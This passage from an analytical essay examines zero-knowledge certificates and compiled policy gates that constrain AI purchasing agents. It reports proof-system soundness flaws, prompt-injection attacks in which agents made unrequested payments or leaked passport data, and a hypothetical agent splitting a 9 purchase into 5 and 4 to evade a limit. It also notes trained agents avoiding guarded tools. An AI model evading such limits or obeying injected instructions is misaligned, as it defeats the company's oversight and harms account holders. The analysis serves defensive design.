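Nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether anyone used the flaw earlier. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, partly because expert reviewers had missed the flaw for years, but they all work on Zcash and have a reason to be optimistic. A payment gate would have the same problem, because its log would contain a valid proof for the payment of 9, 2 and 1, and zero knowledge would hide the 9 from investigators.

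### Searching for missing equations

Automatic tools find some of these faults. Kolozyan and colleagues ran six of them on 70 real bugs in code written in Circom, a widely used language for circuits. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, at least one tool found the bug in 32 of the 70 cases (45.7 per cent). On complete projects, the tools found the bug in only 11 of the 56 cases that still compiled (19.6 per cent), and many runs ended in errors or timeouts. The study didn't count false alarms. The tools also found none of the bugs caused by bad circuit design, probably because detecting them requires a specification of what the circuit should do.

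For zkVMs, the processor's manual serves as a specification. Wen and colleagues derived 60 rules from the manual and from the way proof systems encode numbers. Their program, BEAK, looks for inputs that trigger a rule, alters the prover's record at that step and tests whether the altered record still satisfies the equations. On six zkVMs, it found 25 of 37 known bugs and 14 new ones, which the developers have since fixed. An earlier tool, *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025), found 5 of the same 37. It had already uncovered 11 bugs in three zkVMs, including one in RISC Zero that earlier audits had missed and that earned a $50,000 bounty.

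These results weaken the case for using a zkVM to avoid writing equations. The company no longer has to write its own equations, but it depends on a much larger set that other people wrote. Although more people test that set, a single fault in it affects every policy.

### What a Lean proof of the equations covers

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of faults, including ones that testing misses. In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify the equations of S-two, the newer proof system for the Cairo zkVM. They proved that if a set of tables satisfies the equations, then a genuine run of the Cairo program exists from the agreed start to the agreed end. They could not have proved this if a missing range check had allowed a false run.

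Cairo's older system had few enough equations that the team could export them to Lean and study them directly. S-two has far too many, and a raw list doesn't show why they work. The team therefore translated the equation-generating code into Lean and proved that the translated code produces correct equations. This is close to verifying a compiler, a task that Gabbay's proposal leaves open.

The theorem leaves several things to trust:

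- The Lean version matches the code that StarkWare, the company behind Cairo, actually runs.
- The code that gathers the lookups from all the components works correctly.
- The cryptographic proof really establishes that the tables satisfy the equations.
- The Cairo program expresses what its author meant.

Axiom, the company that develops OpenVM, reported a fault in the third of these on 5 June 2026, one day after the date on Avigad and colleagues' paper about the same proof system. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) explains that the verifier accepted one number from the prover without tying it to the rest of the proof. A prover could choose that number to make a false calculation balance. The Lean theorem was still true, but the faulty verifier did not establish the conditions that the theorem assumes.

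Sun's post originally claimed that an outside audit had missed the flaw. A correction in August said that the audited version from July 2025 was sound and that developers introduced the flaw about eleven months later while reorganising the code. A proof or an audit covers only one version, so the gate's operator needs to know which version is running. Kolozyan and colleagues recommend formal proofs that developers can re-run automatically after every change.

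A purchasing policy is much easier to verify than a zkVM. The policy for the payment of 12 compiles to ten equations and a standard hash, and somebody could prove in Lean that the equations match the predicate. Verifying the hash takes more work, but the same proof can be used for many policies.

### Values left out of the hash

The fault in Cairo's verifier is a common type. If the verifier leaves a value out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, the prover can choose that value after learning the random number. The random test then gives little or no protection, even if every equation is right.

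OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this fault in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In some, the missing value was part of the public statement. At a payment gate, this could let a prover attach a false total to an otherwise acceptable proof. The developers fixed all six between October 2025 and March 2026, and each fix took one or two lines of code.

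OtterSec gives several reasons why independent teams made the same mistake. Research papers usually describe an exchange with a live verifier and don't say exactly what to hash. In a system built from modules, each team may assume another module hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers look for values to leave out. Tests rarely reveal the problem because they use an honest prover.

One defence is to write software that automatically adds every value it reads from the proof to the hash. But the public statement usually arrives separately, so developers still have to add it themselves. Binius64 used such a design and still left its public data out of the hash.

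*The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, Financial Cryptography 2026) describes a less obvious case. A Plonk verifier checks two KZG openings together by combining them with a random weight. The vulnerable verifier computed this weight without hashing the opening proofs, so a prover could forge a proof for any public input and it would always be accepted. The hash did include the public statement, so a reviewer checking only for missing public inputs would not have found the flaw.

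An honest prover never uses that last random number, which may be why the developers thought it needed less care. Auditors found the flaw in September 2023, before the blockchain project Linea released the verifier. The maintainers of gnark, the underlying library, published a fix the next month.

### Circuits that calculate their own test

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) reports a problem that remains even when the verifier hashes everything it should. It affects arguments based on GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR checks a calculation layer by layer, from the output back to the input, with a sum-check at each layer. The prover commits only to the witness, not to the intermediate values, which makes proving fast.

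The usual security argument treats the hash as a random function, but a real hash function is a program, so a circuit can contain it. Khovratovich and colleagues built a circuit that computes a commitment to its own input and then the Fiat–Shamir hash. The circuit's output therefore depends on the point at which the verifier will test it. The prover claims a false output that agrees with the true one at that point, so the verifier accepts it.

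This attack works for every choice of hash function and commitment scheme, as long as the proof system allows circuits deep enough to compute both. (A circuit's depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another.) Choosing a stronger hash is therefore not enough to prevent it.

Nobody would write such a circuit as a purchasing policy by accident. The second result is more worrying for a company that gets its compiled policies from someone else. For almost any circuit, a dishonest author can build another that gives the same output for every input but lets the author prove one chosen false result. Testing would not reveal the difference, so the gate's operator should compile the agreed formula with a compiler it trusts and compare the result with the verifier key it received.

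Some honest circuits also contain what the attack needs. A circuit for recursive proofs has to calculate the verifier's hash, and a general-purpose circuit, which can run any program, can calculate it too. Khovratovich and colleagues sketch attacks on general-purpose circuits. Their attack doesn't seem to apply to very simple circuits with one standard form, such as those for lookups.

Polyhedra, the company behind Expander, changed its system after the researchers contacted it. The researchers suggest using a hash that needs a deeper circuit than the system allows, or making circuits shallower by committing to some intermediate values. It is an open question whether these measures are enough. The researchers know of no similar attack on systems where the prover commits to the whole calculation, such as Plonk and STARKs, but they warn that one may exist.

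So far, simpler mistakes seem to be the greater danger. Expander's developers had responded to this attack by early 2025, but their verifier did not include its public inputs in the hash until January 2026.

### Secrets, quantum computers and conjectures

Anyone who kept the set-up secret for Groth16 or Plonk with KZG could forge a certificate for any payment. To reduce this risk, many people can run the set-up together, each adding their own secret, so that the full secret can be recovered only if every participant keeps or leaks theirs.

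A set-up can be flawed even if everyone deletes their secrets. The set-up for Zcash's first proof system published extra values that a forger could use, a flaw that researchers found in 2018. Wen and colleagues note that it could have allowed unlimited counterfeiting when Zcash's coins were worth about $1 billion. In 2026 an attacker exploited the blockchain application FoomCash, and Rekt News' *Default Settings* attributes the attack to a misconfigured Groth16 verifier.

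A hash-based system may also depend on a set-up that its users have forgotten. STARK proofs are long, so some blockchain projects make a Groth16 proof that the verifier accepted the STARK and publish only the Groth16 proof. Chaliasos and colleagues point out that the combination is only as trustworthy as its weakest part. The combined system needs Groth16's secret set-up and loses the STARK's resistance to quantum computers.

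The company can switch to a hash-based system before quantum computers can forge elliptic-curve proofs, but switching doesn't protect old certificates. Once such computers exist, an auditor examining a Groth16 proof dated 2026 can't tell whether the company forged it the day before. The gate should therefore record a hash of each certificate in a dated log that nobody can alter later. Hash-based systems would also need a larger security margin, because a quantum computer could in principle search 2⁸⁰ possibilities in about 2⁴⁰ steps.

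Many hash-based systems also rely on an unproven conjecture to keep their proofs short. FRI combines lists using random numbers and then checks a few places in the result. A proximity-gap theorem guarantees that if one of the original lists is far from every low-degree polynomial, the combined list is almost always far from all of them too. The conjecture extends this guarantee to lists that are farther away, which makes each check more likely to catch cheating.

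Suppose the prover evaluates its polynomial at four times as many points as its degree. A bad list then passes each check with a probability of about 1/2 under the proven theorems, or about 1/4 under the strongest form of the conjecture. To reach an error of 2⁻⁸⁰, a designer needs 80 checks with the proven bound but only 40 with the conjecture, which makes the proof about half as long. If the conjecture is wrong, those 40 checks may only limit the error to 2⁻⁴⁰, and a prover could make the roughly 2⁴⁰ attempts needed to get a false claim accepted.

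In late 2025, researchers disproved the strongest form of the conjecture and proposed versions that stop slightly short of the old limit. Their result did not produce a practical attack on deployed systems, and designers can restore the security margin by adding checks. Proof size hardly matters for a payment gate, so there is little reason to depend on the conjecture at all.

### When the prover is a capable AI

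Soundness holds against every prover with feasible computing power, so greater intelligence doesn't help an agent cheat a correct system. A very capable AI might find a better way to break the underlying cryptography, which is assumed to be secure because people have failed to find one. But the flaws that AI systems helped find in 2026, described below, were all mistakes in equations or code.

Hornby found the Orchard flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. He is an experienced security engineer who knows Zcash well, and used his own software and prompts to direct the model. Axiom's AI auditor had less human guidance when it examined Cairo's verifier. According to Sun, it started from a general instruction to investigate the code, found the fault by itself and confirmed it by forging a proof.

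zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* reports a third case, in a library for programs that run inside OpenVM. The library checks equations between elliptic-curve elements with the help of a value from the prover, and it failed to check that this value was of the right kind. A malicious prover could make any such equation appear true. If a purchasing policy used the library to verify a supplier's signature, an agent could have invented the invoice. OpenVM's proof system itself was not at fault, and the developers have fixed the library.

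In the same experiment, two generations of general-purpose models found nothing exploitable in OpenVM, whether given simple prompts or expert instructions, although they labelled several findings critical. zkSecurity's specialised system found the bug after more than nine and a half hours, and people confirmed it. The models were also good at writing demonstrations that appeared to work for bugs that didn't exist. Axiom and zkSecurity both have a commercial interest in AI auditing, so their accounts are probably skewed towards successes. However, the developers of the affected systems confirmed and fixed both bugs.

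An attacker can use similar tools and has no reason to report what it finds. A certificate gate also lets the agent run any prover, so an agent that found a missing equation could write its own prover to exploit it. Wilcox and colleagues' argument that few people had the skill to find the Orchard flaw is therefore less reassuring about future flaws than about past ones.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes two AI systems that write Lean proofs about components of the proof systems Plonky3 and RISC Zero. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false theorem pass. People still have to check that the theorem expresses the right property.

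### Limiting the damage

A small verifier is easier to read, test and formally verify, which helps with faults where a value is missing from the hash. It doesn't help when an equation is missing, because the verifier correctly checks whatever equations it has. In the 2024 survey, 99 of the 141 flaws were in circuits, so a small verifier is not enough on its own.

The gate can also require two proofs of the same statement from different proof systems. If each system had a 1 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both having one would be 1 in 10,000. Real flaws are not fully independent. OtterSec found the same mistake in six codebases, and separate systems may share code. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* traces one flaw in the zkVM SP1 to Plonky3, which other systems also use.

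The two systems should therefore use different cryptography, different libraries and separately written equations. The company has to make both proofs for every payment, and a fault in either prover can block a payment that satisfies the policy. Two proofs seem worthwhile for large payments but excessive for a payment of 12.

Restricting who may submit proofs takes less work. Starknet, the blockchain that uses Cairo's proof system, accepts proofs only from an authorised prover, so an outsider couldn't have exploited the flaw that Axiom found. A purchasing company could likewise run its prover on a separate machine and have it sign each proof with a key that the agent can't reach. To get a false proof accepted, a hijacked agent would then need both a flaw in the proof system and a way into that machine. The signature would give the payment service no extra protection against a dishonest company.

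When somebody finds a flaw, the gate needs a way to stop accepting the affected certificates. If every policy and proof-system version has its own verifier key, the operator can do this immediately by removing the affected key from the approved list. Payments under that key then stop, so the company needs a fallback, such as having a manager approve urgent payments.

Removing a key doesn't undo earlier payments, but the gate's log can help find the bad ones. Each past statement contains a commitment to the items. If the company kept the items and the random values, it can try to prove the same statements again under the corrected equations. As long as the flaw wasn't in the commitment itself, a payment with items of 5, 4 and 3 will pass again, and one with items of 9, 2 and 1 will fail.

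The gate should also directly enforce any rule it can check without the proof. Wilcox and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for Zcash, in which the network would count the coins leaving the Orchard pool so that no more can come out than went in. A payment gate can apply its daily limit to the public totals and check the payee against its own list. A forged proof could then still hide an item of 9, but it couldn't push the day's spending over the limit or send money to a payee who isn't on the list.

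## Whether the predicate captures what people want

Suppose the purchasing agent wants a machine part that costs 9 and a box of paper that costs 3. The part is over the limit of 7, so the agent can't make a valid certificate. It asks the supplier to bill the part as two lines, 5 for the housing and 4 for the motor. The supplier signs an invoice with items of 5, 4 and 3, the agent proves that they comply, and the gate pays 12. The invoice is genuine and the proof is correct, but no manager has seen the purchase of the part, even though the company set the limit so that a manager would see every large purchase.

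The company could change the predicate to add up all lines with the same product code before applying the limit, but the agent could then buy the two halves on separate invoices or under separate codes. A weekly limit for each supplier would stop that, but it would also block a team that really needs several small parts. Each of these changes depends on somebody deciding what counts as one purchase.

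*Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends stating the result that must hold instead of listing permitted actions. It is easy to write that a self-driving car must not crash, but rules for when the car may brake or turn would have to anticipate every dangerous situation. A limit on total spending is harder to evade than a limit on each line item. Stating the result works well for budgets, but it doesn't settle which purchases a manager should see.

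In a simulation in *SARC* (2026), an ordinary rule checker blocked every purchase order that broke a hard rule. But in each run of 1,000 orders, spending still went over a rolling limit about 937 times, because nobody had specified what the checker should do when that happened. Once a response was specified, the number fell to about 99. The orders were synthetic, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in real companies.

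A similar failure occurred in the banking test of NOMOS, the rule-checking gate. An agent running on the language model Llama 3.3 followed an attacker's instructions and made four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. The gate allowed the payments because the account's history already contained the payee and the rules that Yu and colleagues had compiled set no limit on the amount.

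### From sentences to rules

Companies write most policies in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate the sentences into predicates. NOMOS uses a language model for one step of this work. For its three customer service domains, Yu and colleagues first prepared a vocabulary of 34 conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and wrote a small program to test each one. The compiler then works as follows:

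1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition in the vocabulary and to the tools that the rule should restrict. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary software compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work. It keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. The software saves each remaining rule with the sentence it came from.

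The airline policy produced 79 proposed rules, of which 10 remained after the checks, the vote and the removal of duplicates. The retail policy produced 53, of which 5 remained. The checks found structural defects in 37 per cent of the airline proposals and 13 per cent of the retail ones. For example, the instruction to identify the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

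A rule can pass these checks and still mean something different from the policy sentence it was compiled from. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The team found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent completed successfully.

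Other mistakes were harder to find. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows customers to upgrade the cabin, and the compiled rule refused both. The team's hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. In a travel test, the policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change, so the user's request to send an email was enough for it to allow an attacker's event.

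A translation can also drop a few important words. If the translation of "patients may read their own records" leaves out "their own", every patient can read every record. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a check for this that doesn't rely on a language model. It looks for ownership phrases in the policy text and reports an error if the generated rule doesn't compare the record's owner with the user.

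Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a more general test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a formal tool then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation was wrong. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the translations are right, because a model may misread a sentence the same way twice.

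People can also test a predicate by trying to prove things about it, as Sankar and colleagues can with LeanGuard's Lean policies. For the purchasing policy, somebody could try to prove that merging two lines of a permitted payment always gives another permitted payment. The attempt would fail, because 5 and 4 merge into 9, and the company would discover the gap before an agent did, provided somebody had thought of the theorem.

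### Policies as solver formulas

ARc, a service from Amazon Web Services, translates whole policies into logic. It checks chatbots' answers instead of agents' actions, but the translation problem is the same. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a language model that turns each passage into variables and rules for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together.

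Three model calls then each translate the chatbot's answer into premises P and a conclusion C. In its strictest setting, ARc accepts the answer only if all three translations agree and the solver finds no case in which the policy and P are true but C is false.

In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a pensioner that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park in the low season. The normal price with the senior discount and tax is $35.75, but the park sells credits worth a dollar for 60 cents. Using them reduces the discount but still lowers the final price to about $35.34. The solver found this case, while two of Anthropic's language models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

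The main test covered 1,689 decisions and used policies that nobody had corrected by hand:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARc accepted | 169 | 10 |
| ARc did not accept | 962 | 548 |

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4 per cent, meaning that only 10 of the 1,689 decisions wrongly accepted an answer. This is different from the cryptographic soundness of a proof system. A system that rejected everything would score 100 per cent on this measure. ARc accepted only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers, and about 1 in 18 of the answers it accepted was wrong. This error rate matters most for a payment gate, because the accepted payments are the ones that go out. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) calls the low acceptance rate a significant weakness.

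These errors can come from translating the policy or from translating the answer. A payment gate avoids the second kind because a payment order is already structured data, but it still depends on the translation of the policy.

After people spent several hours correcting the formal version of an airline's refund policy, ARc accepted 45.5 per cent of correct answers, up from 25 per cent, and wrong acceptances fell from two to none. The test was small, and the reviewers had already seen some of its questions. Long policies also take much more work to review; one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

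Reviewers sometimes have to decide what the policy should mean, because a compiler can't find the right reading if the people who wrote the policy never chose one. The airline's document offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one. The airline policy in the NOMOS tests requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The unguarded agent's violation rate is 66.3 per cent if each change needs its own "yes", but 36.8 per cent if one "yes" covers a whole group of announced changes.

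### Accurate rules and missing rules

Some harms can have no rule even when every rule matches the sentence it encodes. NOMOS produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. In the retail test, the gate cut violations from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent of changes. Of the 40 violations that remained, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had missed. One limits where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

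The hand-written scoring rules originally missed these violations too. Before Yu and colleagues corrected the rules, the measured violation rate with the gate was 3.3 per cent. A low violation rate therefore means only that the agent followed the rules somebody thought to encode and measure.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses an 88-rule policy for a healthcare agent. An earlier team had written guards by hand for 23 of those rules. Even if a compiler reproduced all 23 guards perfectly, that would be no evidence about the other 65 rules.

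Hand-written rules vary in quality as well. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four such gates to an airline test with gpt-4o-mini, a small older model. Without gates, 78 per cent of the agent's failures were silent, meaning the booking database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. The gates raised task completion from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

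Nearly all of the improvement came from the gate that checks whether a customer may cancel. All 161 of its refusals were correct. Another gate had a precision of only 5 per cent, so most of its refusals were presumably mistakes. With the newer gpt-5.2, the four gates raised the success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules.

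An agent can follow the rules and still fail to do its job. The small model still failed 58 per cent of its tasks with the gates in place. NOMOS raised success in its own airline test from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent. That gain could be due to chance for single attempts, but it was clearer when the measure required success in two to four attempts. Retail success changed little, from 52.4 to 50.2 per cent.

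### When the policy needs judgement

Suppose an adviser's agent tries to buy a fund, and the policy allows only investments that are "suitable for this client". No list of equations defines suitability, so the company has to choose a substitute.

A policy could approximate whether an investment suits a client, for example by requiring that the fund's risk score is no higher than the client's and that the purchase uses at most a tenth of the client's savings. The certificate would show that both comparisons hold. But a purchase could pass this test and still be a bad investment for a client who needs the money next month. NOMOS approximates whether a user requested a change by looking for verbs such as "update" and "pay". It refused a genuine request to "add an event" because "add" was not on its list.

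The company could instead appoint a judge, like the expert that rates hotels in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The judge signs its verdict together with the proposed purchase and the client's file, and the relation checks this signature. The certificate then shows that the agreed judge approved this purchase for this file. Everyone can know in advance who will judge, but the judge may be wrong.

Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 actions that their hand-written rules had already classified. Its verdicts differed from the rules' in 77 cases, and in 30 of those the records showed that the model was wrong. For instance, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as past a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Another 43 disagreements came from different readings of the policy. The team had deliberately included many suspected violations, so these figures are not the model's normal error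 rate.

Finally, the company could send the purchase to a person and require their signature. The certificate shows that they approved it, but not how carefully they read it. In the *SARC* simulation, about 130 of every 1,000 orders should have gone to supplier review. A rule that sent these orders to a reviewer missed none of them, but people had to look at about 134 cases. A busy reviewer might start approving them without reading them carefully.

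A company can use the approximate test for clear cases and send the rest to a person. The policy identifier should then show which method applied. A certificate labelled "risk score within limit" is less likely to mislead an auditor than one labelled "suitable", even if both use the same equations.

### Who may set and change the predicate

In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, the governance team signs each predicate, because an agent that could choose its own could choose one that permits everything. But an agent or attacker can still change what a predicate permits by changing the data it reads. If the policy allows payments to anyone in the transaction history, an attacker could send the account a small payment and become a permitted payee. Yu and colleagues warn about this attack but did not test it, because the attacks in their banking test couldn't create transactions.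 A list of approved suppliers therefore needs the same protection as the predicate that uses it.

Writing a new policy for each task while the agent is working is also risky. A system called Progent uses a language model to write the policy from the user's request. In the banking test, Yu and colleagues used the same model for the agent and for Progent's policies. Progent cut successful attacks from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent, while the fixed NOMOS rules cut them to zero. In all the tasks where attacks still succeeded against Progent, the user had asked for something like "pay the bill, like last month" without naming an account, so the generated policy couldn't restrict who received the money. Yu's team was testing a competitor and could run only its automatic version, since Progent's hand-written policies were not available.

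NOMOS also used the agent's model to translate the written policies. But it did so before the agent started work, and people could read the finished rules. An agent can safely suggest changes to its policy as long as somebody else has to approve them, and its suggestions may be useful because it sees which legitimate payments fail.

The company can treat stricter and looser changes differently. A new predicate only tightens the policy if, for every action a,

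new(a) implies old(a)

A solver can test whether a change loosens the policy by searching for an action that the new predicate allows and the old one forbids. If the limit rises from 7 to 8, the solver finds an item of 8, but if the limit falls to 5, no such action exists. According to Yu and colleagues, a later version of Progent uses a solver to classify changes this way. A company could let one administrator tighten a limit immediately but require two people to approve a looser one. In a contract between two companies, both should have to approve any change.

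### Training an agent to pass the gate

A gate's decisions can also serve as training data. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used rules that NOMOS had compiled, but no cryptographic proofs. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, attempted banking, travel and office tasks while attackers hid instructions in the data it read. Software then replayed each attempt through the gate.

For the main experiment, the software paired a good and a bad attempt at the same task. The good attempt completed the task without a forbidden action, while the bad one ended immediately after a forbidden action. Training made the model more likely to behave as in the good attempt and less likely to behave as in the bad one.

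On new tasks, the share of runs with a forbidden action fell from 37.2 to 10.3 per cent, and successful attacks fell from 12.4 to 0.5 per cent. The agent completed slightly more tasks than before, 39.9 per cent instead of 35.5. Other choices of bad example worked less well:

| Bad examples used in training | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 37.2% |
| failed attempts without a forbidden action | 31.9% |
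| attempts in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% |
| any failed attempts | 20.2% |
| attempts with a forbidden action, ending there | 10.3% |

To test whether compliance carried over to new rules, Yu trained a model only on banking and travel tasks and tested it on office tasks. Runs with a forbidden action fell from 34.8 to 16.7 per cent, close to the 14.1 per cent of a model that had also trained on office tasks. But most of the improvement involved tools that had also appeared in the travel tasks. Runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1 per cent to zero, while runs with a forbidden file deletion, which was possible only in the office tasks, rose from 3.9 to 8.3 per cent.

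Compliance therefore extended to some rules outside the training set. The experiment can't show whether the agent also avoided harms the gate doesn't check for, because it counted only breaches of the gate's rules for office tasks as violations. For example, a payment to a known payee counts as compliant even if an attacker ordered it.

Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding guarded tools. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. On travel tasks that required a change, such as adding a calendar event, success fell from 64.3 per cent to zero. In a separate airline experiment, one version of the agent stopped making changes. It broke no rules in 60 conversations and still passed 31.7 per cent of them, presumably because those tasks required no changes.

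The gate's mistakes can also enter the training data. In 71 successful training runs, the gate had marked an action as forbidden, and in 26 of these the user had requested that action. Yu recommends looking for such refusals before training begins.

The opposite mistake could teach an agent to split purchases. If the agent happened to bill a part costing 9 as 5 and 4 and the gate accepted the payment, this method would treat the run as a good example. Yu doesn't report any such behaviour. Still, a company that trains its agent this way should keep some checks out of the training, because an agent that has learned to satisfy the gate will rarely be refused, whether or not it does what the company wants.

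### Where formal rules work best

Critics of formal policies object that many important harms are hard to state as predicates. A reply that misleads a client may involve no tool call for a gate to check. In the travel test, four of the five attacks that succeeded against NOMOS made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply. With Llama 3.3, another attack made the agent email a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned. The policy allowed this because it only forbade sending such details to addresses the user hadn't mentioned.

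*Proof-Carrying Contracts* accepts that enforcement can't repair a flawed agreement. It says companies can start from reviewed templates, because many agreements cover the same few operations, such as payments, access to documents and bookings. This is a good answer for the purchasing limit, because auditors have long known about split orders, and a template could include a rule against them that a company writing its first policy might forget.

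The NOMOS results suggest that a template that suits one kind of work may not suit another. Its rules for payments and messages both restrict the agent largely to recipients the user has identified. In banking, the gate lowered success on ordinary tasks from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a test with Slack, a workplace messaging service, it blocked every attack, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has to find first, such as an article a colleague posted, and the rule can't distinguish this from following an attacker's link.

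Formal predicates therefore seem most useful for payments and other actions where the user can name the target in advance. Even for these actions, companies that share a policy template share its gaps, so an agent that learns to get around one company's policy by splitting purchases could do the same at all the others.
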